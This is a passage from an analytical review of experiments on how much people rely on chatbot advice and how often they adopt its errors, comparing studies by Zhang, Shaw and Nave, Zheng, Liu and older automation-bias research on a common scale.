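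Fu and Hanaki also found that the quality of the advice mattered most for students who gave it a lot of weight. Greater reliance on ChatGPT therefore increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. Greater reliance improved accuracy in this experiment because the advice was usually a little better than the students' own answers.

ChatGPT's advantage depends on who the human advisor is. In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students, some of whom received estimates from academic linguists. The average weight was 0.551 for the linguists, 0.505 for ChatGPT and 0.322 for students from the earlier sessions. The difference between the linguists and ChatGPT was small but statistically significant. ChatGPT's average weight had fallen from 0.592 in the earlier sessions, although the quality of its advice had not changed. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about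 AI's ability to detect AI-written text had shifted in between.

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found no significant difference between advice attributed to a chatbot and advice attributed to a human "expert". In that experiment, 118 Berkeley students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. The advice always came from a GPT-3.5 model, but about half of the students believed it came from an expert. Some also saw a written justification. After each question, the students learned the right answer.

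Zhang had to adapt the weight of advice, because there is no halfway point between options A and C. Students instead divided 100% of their confidence among the four options, both before and after seeing the advice. Zhang treated the advice as a claim that one option was 100% certain, and calculated

weight of advice = (final confidence in the advised option − first confidence in it) ÷ (100% − first confidence in it).

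A student whose confidence in the advised option rises from 40% to 70% has moved 30 of the 60 possible percentage points, so the weight is 0.5. Zhang recorded a weight of zero when confidence in the advised option fell, which happened on about 6% of the questions.

The advisor's label, the justification and whether the advice was right had no significant effect on the weight. For the label, this is only weak evidence of no effect. Calling the advisor an expert rather than a chatbot lowered the weight by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the result is compatible with a preference for the chatbot as large as the 12-point preference for algorithms in Logg's attraction experiment. Zhang estimates that detecting an effect of the size observed would take a sample about four times as large.

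The estimate for correctness is more precise. Students gave right advice only 1.3 points more weight than wrong advice, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so they appear to have moved about as far toward the model's errors as toward its right answers.

Before receiving advice, students were already more likely to favour an option if it was right. Zhang therefore also compared cases in which students began with similar confidence in the advised option. In this comparison they looked more discerning, giving right advice about 5 points more weight than wrong advice. Nearly all of this difference came from students who saw written justifications, so reading the reasons apparently helped them tell good advice from bad. The effect was modest, however, and Zhang had not planned this analysis in advance.

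The students also gave the advice too little weight overall. They chose the right answer 42% of the time alone and 57% with advice, while the model was right 64% of the time. Zhang calculates that a constant weight of 0.61 would have given the best scores. The average weight the students actually gave is uncertain, because Zhang reports it as 0.367 in the main text, 0.337 in a table and 0.237 in an appendix. One of the two higher figures is probably right, because the students' average confidence in the advised option rose from 36% to 59%, a little over a third of the way to 100%.

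The students trusted the model too little, but they lost more by ignoring its advice completely on some questions and accepting it completely on others, often the wrong ones. Zhang scored their confidence with a measure of error, so lower is better. Their final answers scored 0.673. Giving the advice the same weight on every question would have scored 0.556 with the best possible weight, and 0.588 with a weight equal to the students' own average. They could therefore have made up most of the shortfall without trusting the model any more on average.

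The advisor's observed accuracy affected students more than whether it was labelled a chatbot or an expert. Students gave the chatbot's advice about 8 points more weight if its previous answer had been right than if it had been wrong. For the supposed expert, the difference was about 4 points. The larger difference for the chatbot resembles the harsher treatment of algorithms in Dietvorst's experiments, but the gap between the two advisors was not significant at the 5% level. Students kept using the advice even though the advisor was wrong on more than a third of the questions.

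The highest average weight, 0.65, comes from Niszczota and Abbas (2023), *GPT has become financially literate*. They asked 184 people online how much a woman must save each month to have $33,333 in four years, at 4.5% interest. GPT's answer, $637.50, was within half a percent of the correct one. For comparison, they cite an average weight of 0.39 from Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis.

Nobody in this study received human advice, so the comparison is not a fair test of chatbots against people. The problem was also hard. Half of the participants' first answers were off by 85% or more, so many of them may have known they were guessing. People appear to give advice more weight when they think they know less, whether or not they are right about how much they know. Those who rated their financial knowledge as low gave GPT a weight of 0.74, and those who rated it higher gave 0.59, but scores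 on a test of financial knowledge did not predict the weight. Zhang also found that students gave advice about 6 points more weight in subjects they felt uncomfortable with.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested ways of helping people rely on a language model only when it is right. They used both kinds of task, questions from the American law-school admission test and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer helped with the admission questions, but nothing they tried improved reliance on the estimates. Numerical estimates seldom match exactly, as multiple-choice answers often do, so the researchers had to count a first estimate as agreeing with the advice even when the two differed somewhat.

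### Why movement is not adoption

In Niszczota and Abbas's experiment, 28% of people submitted exactly GPT's answer, 11% moved past it, 36% moved part of the way towards it, 22% did not move and 3% moved in the opposite direction. The average of 0.65 is therefore not the share of people who adopted GPT's answer.

The adoption rate depends on how closely an estimate must match the advice. It is 28% if only exact matches count, and about 50% if everyone who moved at least 98% of the way counts. Many of those who stopped just short of the advice may have rounded it. Neither rate can be calculated from the average weight.

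Zhang's students also tended toward extremes. They gave the advice no weight on 40% of the questions, and the weights had a second, smaller peak at full adoption. Half of the weights were below 0.15 and a quarter were above 0.67, so the average of about a third describes few individual answers.

Zhang's version of the measure has a further complication because it tracks confidence, which can change without changing the student's answer. Suppose one student goes from 80% to 100% confidence in the advised option. Her weight is 1, the maximum, but she would have chosen that option anyway. Another student goes from 10% to 55%. His weight is only 0.5, but he has switched to the advisor's answer. If the advice was wrong, only the student with the lower weight adopted the error because of it.

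Wrong advice can make people's numerical estimates worse even if nobody adopts it. For example, ten people might each guess that a bridge is 110 metres long, when it is really 100, and then see an aid's estimate of 200. If all ten move 40% of the way towards 200, they each end at 146. The follow rate is zero because nobody has adopted the aid's answer, but everyone's error has grown from 10 metres to 46. If instead four people accept 200 and six stay at 110, the follow rate is 40%, but the average weight on the advice is still 0.4 and the average error is still 46 metres.

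## How often do people adopt wrong answers from chatbots?

In four studies from 2026, people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained errors, but only two report how often people accepted the errors. The rate was 80% for short puzzles. It ranged from 39% to 66% for everyday plans, depending on what the researchers counted and whether the chatbot asked the person questions first. The other two studies measured how often people still admitted that they did not know an answer, and how many planted errors ended up in finished work.

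Three of the four studies are preprints, posted before peer review. The fourth, the study of finished work, appeared in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The participants were students, visitors to a university laboratory and online workers, rather than professionals such as physicians or caseworkers deciding real cases.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran their first experiment in a university laboratory. Of the 359 participants, 121 solved seven puzzles alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. The model had hidden instructions to give wrong answers at random about half of the time, and it gave a short explanation with every answer. These participants could ask it as often as they liked and typed their own final answers. Shaw and Nave counted an error as adopted when a participant used the chat for a puzzle and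 then submitted the chatbot's wrong answer.

When the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, participants used it on 52.8% of puzzles and followed it on 79.8% of those (95% confidence interval 76% to 83%). The interval appears to treat every puzzle as independent, although each participant answered several, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

When the chatbot was right, participants asked it about as often (54.4%) as when it was wrong, and followed it 92.7% of the time. Following it more often when it was right doesn't prove that they could judge its reasoning, because someone who solved the puzzle before asking would agree with the chatbot only when it was right.

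Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles. If they did as well on the rest as they would have without a chatbot, wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

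By that estimate, only about a third of the adopted errors (27 of every 80) replaced what would have been a right answer. In the other cases, the person would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave treat the gap between 71.0% and 31.5% as the behavioral signature of cognitive surrender. But even people who carefully weigh advice from an unreliable source will usually do better when the source is right.

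They also describe surrender as broader than automation bias, because it is a general readiness to let a machine do one's thinking and not just a particular kind of mistake. The idea may be useful, but they counted commission errors, as Skitka did in the simulated cockpit, so the new name doesn't prevent a comparison with the older research.

Access to the chatbot did not make people less accurate overall. Participants who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without it. Confidence rose more than accuracy. After the last puzzle, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, averaging 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. If these ratings can be read as percentages, both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it.

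Participants whose chatbot was set to be wrong more often were not significantly less confident than the others. They apparently hadn't noticed how unreliable it was, even though it was wrong far more often than most people would expect.

A participant whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after asking the chatbot, compared with a participant with average trust. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so how the session went may have influenced it.

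People who scored one standard deviation above average on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answers that average scorers had. They can probably solve more of the puzzles themselves, which gives them a right answer to compare with the chatbot's wrong one, so the difference may have little to do with their attitude to chatbots. People who enjoy hard thinking asked the chatbot less often, but when they did ask, they were not reliably less likely to follow it.

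Press reports on Shaw and Nave's research say that people followed the chatbot's wrong answers either 80% or 73% of the time, and both figures are in the preprint. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone. The 73% (73.2% before rounding) pools all three experiments and a small online sample. It includes people who had only 30 seconds per puzzle and people who received payments and feedback for right answers. This last group followed only 58% of the wrong answers, which lowered the average.

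The 80% figure is better for people who work without a deadline, a bonus or feedback. The 73% figure is an average over conditions the researchers chose, and it would have been different if, for example, they had paid more participants for accuracy.

In the pooled data, when people asked the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and gave the right one in 19.7% of cases, and gave another wrong answer in 7.1%. About three-quarters of rejections therefore led to the right answer. Shaw and Nave classify these correct rejections as "cognitive offloading", their term for using a tool strategically to help one's own reasoning. The label seems odd, since these people reached the right answer by rejecting the tool's answer.

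### Questions that people could decline to answer

Shaw and Nave's experiment measured whether people were right or wrong. Outside a laboratory, people can also say that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to say so.

The researchers asked online participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the hairstyle of a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. One group answered alone, while the other could send each question to Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that almost always got them wrong. Participants in both groups could decline to answer.

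In Study 1a, with 314 participants, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the chatbot declined 6%. The chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran Study 1b with 310 new participants, in which anyone who asked saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. In that study, people working alone declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask declined 3%. Blank responses and random typing counted as declining, while a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

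Neither experiment measured how often people adopted errors, because the outcome was whether they answered at all, not whether their answer matched the chatbot's. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how often people followed the chatbot, even in their supplement. Later experiments in the series come closer to measuring this. When nothing was at stake, participants who could choose whether to ask the chatbot did so on about 90% of the questions, and the chatbot reduced the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, so the chatbot did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

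Even the 9.2% may not reflect much independent thinking, because a few of the stored "wrong" answers were partly right. One of the three answers about the turtle in the film *Momo* was that it is green, which the researchers' key accepts. One of the answers about the football uniform was white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". A participant who copied every stored answer would have been right on one question in 18 (6%), or on two (11%) if the white uniform counted. The actual score of 9.2% is within that range, as one would expect if nearly everybody copied, though it doesn't prove that everybody did.

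People asked about film details much more often than Shaw and Nave's participants asked about puzzles (about 90% compared with 53%). One likely reason is that people can work out a puzzle but not the color of a uniform they have forgotten or never seen. The samples also differed, since Shaw and Nave's participants came to a laboratory and these people worked online.

The fall in "I don't know" answers may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was nearly always wrong. Nobody told the participants that the questions had been picked to make the model fail. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading commercial models, all three missed the hardest one but were frequently right on the others, so people used to such chatbots had some reason to expect a decent answer.

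These two experiments also had no penalty for wrong answers, so participants who had no idea of the answer were better off giving a suggestion with even a 20% chance of being right than leaving a blank. A high rate of answering is therefore weak evidence that people were too ready to believe the chatbot. Repeating a chatbot's suggestion could still do harm in ordinary life, where the person who hears a confident answer may not know that it came from a chatbot and that nobody checked it.

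Marcoccia and colleagues also contrast their results with the egocentric discounting found in judge-advisor experiments, where people give their own answers more weight than an advisor's. The contrast is less surprising than they suggest. People can only favor their own answer if they already have one, and many of Marcoccia's participants did not, since people working alone declined more than a third of the questions. This explains less well why people in the later experiments gave up right answers.

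### A single error in a longer answer

People often ask chatbots for more than a number or a color. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 online participants three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a car, planning a night in New York or having a smart lock installed. For each decision, the chatbot presented a plan of about 200 words, with a paragraph on each of three choices. Each participant saw one plan that met every stated requirement and two that each broke one. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but a faulty plan relied on a delivery that took two weeks.

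Participants were instructed to check the plan against the requirements, which stayed on the screen next to it, so checking took little effort. They were also experienced online workers with very high approval ratings, and most said they often or always checked details when they used AI.

Participants could accept a plan as it was or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed, so an adopted error can be counted in two ways. When the chatbot presented its plan without asking anything first, participants accepted 39% of the faulty plans whole. They left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 57% of the faulty plans, which includes plans where they asked for changes elsewhere but missed the error.

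The 57% is the better measure of adoption, since somebody who wants a different restaurant but keeps the illegal booking fee has still adopted the error. It may be slightly too low, because people could also mark the faulty paragraph because of their tastes, not the error. People named the error in writing for only 38% of the faulty plans. No group planned without the chatbot, so these figures can't be compared with unaided accuracy.

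The experiment mainly tested what happens when a chatbot asks clarifying questions before it answers. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves. They accepted 52% of the faulty plans whole, compared with 39% for participants who got no questions. They also left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 66% of the plans, compared with 57%, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

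Participants who had answered questions also spent less time reading the plans (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and felt that the chatbot understood them better. Their trust in it was not significantly higher.

People also left the faulty paragraph unmarked more often when it was in a part of the plan the chatbot had asked about (72%) than when it was in the part it had not asked about (59%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. Or they may have liked these paragraphs more because the paragraphs followed the preferences they had just stated. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, people can overlook a plan's failure to meet their needs when it follows their stated preferences.

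At the end of the session, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. The answers suggest that people usually adopted errors because they had not noticed them.

| What participants later reported | Faulty plans | Left the faulty paragraph unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 162 | 24% |
| Suspected a problem but did not identify it | 84 | 90% |
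| Noticed no problem | 114 | 92% |

People who suspected an error but could not identify it kept the faulty paragraph about as often as people who suspected nothing. Some participants may have claimed to have noticed an error that they learned about only from the explanation. If so, the 24% is too high an estimate for people who really had noticed.

These rates also depend on the kind of error. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues compared broken requirements with factual errors, in which the plan contradicted its own source. Six people identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error, which required comparing the plan with its source. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people caught them.

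The 57% therefore applies to errors that people could find by reading what was already in front of them. The rate would probably have been higher for made-up facts, the errors people usually worry about with chatbots, but the pilot is too small to estimate by how much.

### Errors that end up in finished work

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tracked whether errors planted in a chatbot's answers ended up in longer pieces of work. They gave 77 participants from two universities a chatbot based on GPT-4, access to a search engine, and 15 minutes for each piece of work. They instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if participants challenged them.

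| Task | Planted errors | How the researchers scored adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | a plausible but wrong ranking | how much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it, rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| Summarize a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | altered facts in the summary ÷ 11 |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details | false details in the itinerary ÷ 20 |

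None of these scores is a follow rate. For the survival task, Liu and colleagues measured how far each ranking was from one by experts, then rescaled the differences so that the participant with the best change in accuracy scored 0 and the one with the worst scored 1. Suppose the chatbot moved the first participant's ranking 10 points closer to the experts' and the second's 40 points further away. Someone whose accuracy did not change would then score 0.2 (10 ÷ 50), despite having adopted no error on balance.

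The scores for the other two tasks have the opposite problem, because they count every planted error, including those a participant never saw. A person who asks the chatbot only about museums might see eight of the 20 false details and copy all eight into the itinerary. She would score 40%, even though she copied every false detail she saw. Participants who write short summaries can also avoid errors just by leaving out the passages that contain them.

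Liu and colleagues present the scores as histograms and give no average in the main text, so their results don't add a figure to the range. The results also don't show how often people would choose to consult a chatbot, because the researchers told participants to use one and made the tasks too long to finish comfortably without it.

The study's record of how participants worked is more useful. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and the researchers looked for patterns that went with high or low scores. In the trip-planning task, high scorers typically pasted five or six passages in a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. Low scorers pasted one to three and sometimes reworked the text.

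In the summary and trip-planning tasks, careful reading of the instructions at the start was associated with low scores and never with high ones. Some people with low scores reported making their own outline before using the chatbot. This fits the judge-advisor experiments, in which people who already have an answer hold on to it. But Liu and colleagues did not assign anyone to make an outline first, and people who do may be more careful or know more about the subject.

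Not everyone who adopted errors was careless. In the survival task, one pattern associated with high scores was a long pause followed by typing and deleting in the chat window. The log covers only nine such participants, but some of them raised sensible objections in their messages. One asked about the lack of air on the moon. Another participant said they asked for the results and then argued: "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

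That participant scrutinized an error closely before adopting it, which is the opposite of cognitive surrender. Telling people to question the chatbot might help someone who pastes a ranking without reading it, but this participant had already questioned it and needed a source other than the chatbot.

### Lower rates do not always mean better judgement

To tell whether people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, we need to know how often they accept each. People accepted fewer wrong answers for plans (39%) than for puzzles (80%), which may mean that they checked plans more carefully or only that they rejected more plans, good and bad alike.

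| Study | What counts as acceptance | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | submits the chatbot's answer after asking | 80% | 93% | 13 |
| Zheng and colleagues, no questions first | accepts the whole plan | 39% | 61% | 22 |
| Zheng and colleagues, questions first | accepts the whole plan | 52% | 76% | 24 |
| Zheng and colleagues, no questions first | leaves the paragraph unmarked | 57% | 81% | 24 |
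| Zheng and colleagues, questions first | leaves the paragraph unmarked | 66% | 88% | 22 |

Acceptance rates for wrong answers differ by as much as 41 points, but the gaps between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are all between 13 and 24 points. People who saw a plan without questions first accepted only 39% of the faulty plans, but they also rejected 39% of the correct ones, often because they preferred a different option. Much of the gap between 80% and 39% therefore exists because a plan gives people more to object to than a number does.

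Zheng's participants were still somewhat better than Shaw and Nave's at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zheng's participants had a list of requirements to check answers against, while Shaw and Nave's could check an answer only by solving the puzzle themselves. Some of Shaw and Nave's 13 points may also come from people who had already solved the puzzle before asking the chatbot.

The table also shows that clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct plans by 15 points and of faulty plans by 13 points, so they seem to have made people more accepting in general. That may be worthwhile when a chatbot is usually right, because people would spend less time on needless changes, but the extra errors could easily outweigh the time saved when it is often wrong.

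## Are the chatbot rates higher once all are put on one scale?

On a common scale, wrong chatbot answers did about as much harm as wrong advice from the most misleading of the older decision aids. They did more harm than wrong computer readings did in two of the three electrocardiogram studies.

A suitable scale is the share of right answers that people lose when the aid is wrong:

share of right answers lost = accuracy loss ÷ accuracy without the aid.

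If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, a group that would have got 95% right alone loses about a fifth of its right answers, while a group that would have got 25% right loses four-fifths. The share of right answers lost is close to the switch rate, but calculating it requires only a comparison group, not a first answer from each person.

### Converting the puzzle experiment

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to give a wrong answer, and followed its answer 79.8% of those times. They therefore followed a wrong answer on 42% of these puzzles. They scored 14.3 percentage points lower on them than people without a chatbot, who got 45.8% right, so they got 31% fewer right than they would have without it (14.3 ÷ 45.8).

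The 31% includes puzzles on which people didn't ask the chatbot and so never saw its wrong answer. Everyone who used the cockpit aid saw its instructions, so a fair comparison should include only the puzzles on which people asked. If the chatbot made no difference on the other puzzles, accuracy on the ones where people asked fell by about 27 points, a loss of 59% of the right answers.

The puzzles that the chatbot answered correctly provide a check on that assumption. Participants consulted the chatbot on 54.4% of them and followed it 92.7% of the time, which gave them 50.4 right answers per 100 puzzles. They got 71.0 right in total. Each puzzle has only one right answer, so anyone who rejected the chatbot's answer got the puzzle wrong, and the other 20.6 right answers came from the 45.6 puzzles on which participants didn't ask. Their accuracy on those was 45%, almost the same as the 46%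 for people without a chatbot. Having the chatbot available apparently had little effect when people didn't use it, and they didn't use it mainly for puzzles they couldn't solve.

The conversion also assumes that a wrong answer from the chatbot never helped anyone. If a poor explanation led some people to notice the trick in a puzzle, the others must have lost more than 59% of their right answers.

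Shaw and Nave's third experiment gave a similar result for people who received no payments or feedback. They answered 42.4% of puzzles correctly without the chatbot and 30.7% when it was available but wrong, a relative drop of 28% across all puzzles.

### The older aids on the same scale

The table applies the same calculation to the other studies, using unrounded figures where possible. A dash means the study did not report the data needed for the calculation.

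| Study and task | Right without the aid | Follow rate | Accuracy loss in points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, all puzzles | 46% | 42% of all puzzles | 14 | 31% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles on which people asked | 46% (estimate) | 80% | 27 | 59% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, film details | 28% | – | 18 | 67% |
| Zheng and colleagues, everyday plans | – | 57% | – | – |
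| Skitka, simulated flight | – | 65% | – | – |
| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing alerts | 93% | 64% | 57 | 61% |
| Hillson, electrocardiograms | 30% | 87% | 17 | 57% |
| Southern, electrocardiograms | 74% | 40% | 15 | 20% |
| Tsai, electrocardiograms | 57% | 52% | 8 | 15% |

The electrocardiogram figures are approximate. For those studies, "right" means only that people avoided the computer's particular error, and some may have made a different one.

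The chatbot figures, 59% and 67%, are near the top of the range. But Lyell's students and Hillson's readers, whose software only flagged a medicine or printed a diagnosis, lost almost as many of their right answers.

Skitka's cockpit aid probably belongs with them. Students who used it followed 65% of its wrong instructions, so they responded correctly to at most 35% of those six events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 84% of all events in the session. If they did equally well on those six, the aid reduced correct responses by at least 49 percentage points, or 58%.

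Four of these figures fall so close to 60% partly by luck. In Hillson's control group, people avoided the computer's error on only 17 of 57 occasions, so a few more or fewer such occasions could have changed the 57% figure a lot.

The two low figures come from doctors performing a task from their own work. Neither chatbot study with a comparison group tested professionals in their own field, so the gap between 15% and 59% may be due to expertise rather than technology. None of these researchers compared a chatbot with an older aid on the same task, which would have been a more direct test.

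Ranking by follow rate would be misleading. Hillson's computer has the highest rate at 87%, higher than the puzzle chatbot's 80%, but people lost only 17 points with the computer, compared with 27 with the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a trend outside experiments by having three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms involving AI. They counted a case as overreliance only if all three models agreed. The yearly number of such cases grew between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, while their share of all reported incidents did not decline. This is weak evidence about rates, because nobody knows how often people used AI during those years without anything going wrong.

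### Design choices that change the rate

Some of the differences in the table come from how researchers set up their experiments, and would arise with any technology.

The more tempting an error is, the more people follow it, but the smaller the share who do so because of the aid. False alerts caused about 88% of the errors that Lyell's students made in agreement with them. The share was a little over a third for Southern's doctors and for users of Shaw and Nave's puzzle chatbot, and 20% for Hillson's readers. If the puzzle chatbot had given a less tempting wrong answer, such as that the ball costs seven cents, fewer people would probably have followed it, but nearly all who did would have done so because of the chatbot.

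Letting people choose whether to ask the chatbot also changes which people the rate is calculated from. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice trusted AI more than the 170 who used it once or never (4.44 compared with 3.45 on their scale). They also enjoyed hard thinking slightly less. The test of these differences appears to count each person several times, since it has more than 2,000 degrees of freedom for 485 people. That would make the differences look more certain than they are, though a trust gap of about one point would probably still be statistically significant if each person were counted once.

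People who trust AI more are also more likely to follow its errors, so the 80% rate among people who chose to ask the chatbot describes a fairly trusting group. If the chatbot had given its answer unprompted, as the cockpit aid did, an estimated 67 to 80 of every 100 answers would have matched its wrong answer. The low figure applies if the people who chose not to ask would have ignored the chatbot's answer completely. They did not ask on 47 of every 100 puzzles, and they would still have got about 54% of those wrong. If nearly all those mistakes were the same tempting answer the chatbot gave, they would add about 25 matching answers to the 42 from people who asked. The high figure applies if they would have followed the chatbot as often as the people who asked. The cockpit aid's 65% is just below this range.

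The order in which people answer and see the advice probably matters too, but we can't tell how much from these studies. In Westbrook's study, clinicians who answered before consulting the system gave up 24% of their right answers, compared with 59% for puzzles. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians often found correct information, while the 59% covers only cases where the advice was wrong. If the system had misled the clinicians in half of the cases, and they had given up right answers only in those cases, the comparable figure would be 48%. To measure the effect of order, researchers would have to give everyone the same wrong advice and randomly assign some people to answer before seeing it.

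### What a 50% error rate does to the results

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time. The classic experiments on aid reliability showed a more complicated pattern than people watching an unreliable aid closely and relaxing with a reliable one.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation. In the main version, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They also had to spot any fault the system missed. For some participants, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When participants only had to watch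 the gauges, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe one of these experiments in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the system caught either 14 of them (87.5%) or nine (56%). People whose system varied in reliability were soon noticing more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with a constant system noticed far fewer. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose system missed seven faults every ten minutes were about as inattentive as those whose system missed two.

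The researchers' explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device early on if it always behaves the same way, and then stop questioning it. But the experiment had only 24 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a real effect of reliability. It also measured omission errors, while the chatbot experiments measure commission errors, and people prone to one may not be prone to the other.

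If people follow the same share of errors however common the errors are, a more accurate aid still causes less harm. At an 80% follow rate, a chatbot that is wrong half the time leads to 40 adopted errors per 100 consultations, and one that is wrong 10% of the time leads to eight. Even if people trusted the more accurate chatbot so much that they followed 95% of its errors, they would adopt only 9.5 per 100.

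Shaw and Nave's participants apparently did not notice how unreliable the chatbot was, so most of them presumably trusted it as much as they would trust an ordinary chatbot. The 80% figure might therefore also apply to chatbots that are wrong less often.

The chatbot's error rate has a much larger effect on whether consulting it is a good idea. By the calculation above, people who asked the chatbot got about 93% of the puzzles right when it was right and 19% when it was wrong, compared with 46% without it. If those figures held at other error rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong on about 63% of the puzzles before asking it made people less accurate than working without it. If it were wrong on 10%, people who asked would get about 85% right.

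A current chatbot would presumably seldom get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems have reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. They still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. A chatbot can therefore have a low error rate overall and still be wrong most of the time on one kind of question. People who ask that kind of question without knowing about the weakness are in much the same position as Shaw and Nave's participants.

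In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such uneven performance. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules made it best to bid what using the tool was worth to them.

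People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because such failures make a tool look unpredictable.

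Bids fell by only six cents between the best and worst versions of the tool, while the tool's apparent value fell by 20 cents. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average, and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents. Participants had to write their own requests, so some may have expected their success to depend on their own skill as well as on the tool's record.

A bid measures willingness to use a tool, so it is closer to a consultation rate than a follow rate. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have accepted a wrong diagram. But its participants saw every failure and then a summary of the error rate, and they still adjusted only modestly. The puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment got no feedback, so it is not surprising that they did not adjust.

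### Is cognitive surrender different in kind from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave believe that people adopt a chatbot's errors through a different mental process, which could be true even if the rates are similar. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system, outside the brain, that can replace both. They contrast the particular errors of automation bias with "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence". In their account, someone who surrenders to a chatbot stops deliberating altogether and may come to regard its reasoning as their own.

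This contrast relies on too narrow a definition of automation bias. Mosier and Skitka's group already defined it as using a cue in place of vigilant information seeking, and omission and commission errors were just the results they could count. A student who obeys the cockpit aid without looking at the gauges has also stopped deliberating about that event. Other researchers use the two ideas together. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a surrender to AI in which fluent interfaces induce "severe automation bias".

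Shaw and Nave's evidence for surrender consists of follow rates, accuracy and confidence. Follow rates can't distinguish surrender from automation bias, because both lead people to submit the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave also list other ways people could arrive at the same answer, including checking the chatbot's answer before adopting it.

Accuracy is no better as a common scale, because people who behave very differently can get the same score.

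- In one version, 74 people copy the answer without thinking and the other 26 ignore it. Nineteen of those 26 solve the puzzle themselves. If the chatbot is right, 93 people get the right answer (74 + 19). If it is wrong, 19 do.
- In another version, all 100 work on the puzzle before they ask, and 46 solve it. If the chatbot is right, those 46 keep their answer and 47 of the others switch to the chatbot's, so 93 are right. If it is wrong, 27 of the 46 are talked out of their answer and 19 are right.

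Both versions match the accuracy that Shaw and Nave's figures imply for people who asked the chatbot, and both are compatible with their follow rate of 80%. The share of people who surrender is three-quarters in one version and zero in the other. Both have the same large gap between people's accuracy when the chatbot is right and when it is wrong, which Shaw and Nave call the signature of surrender.

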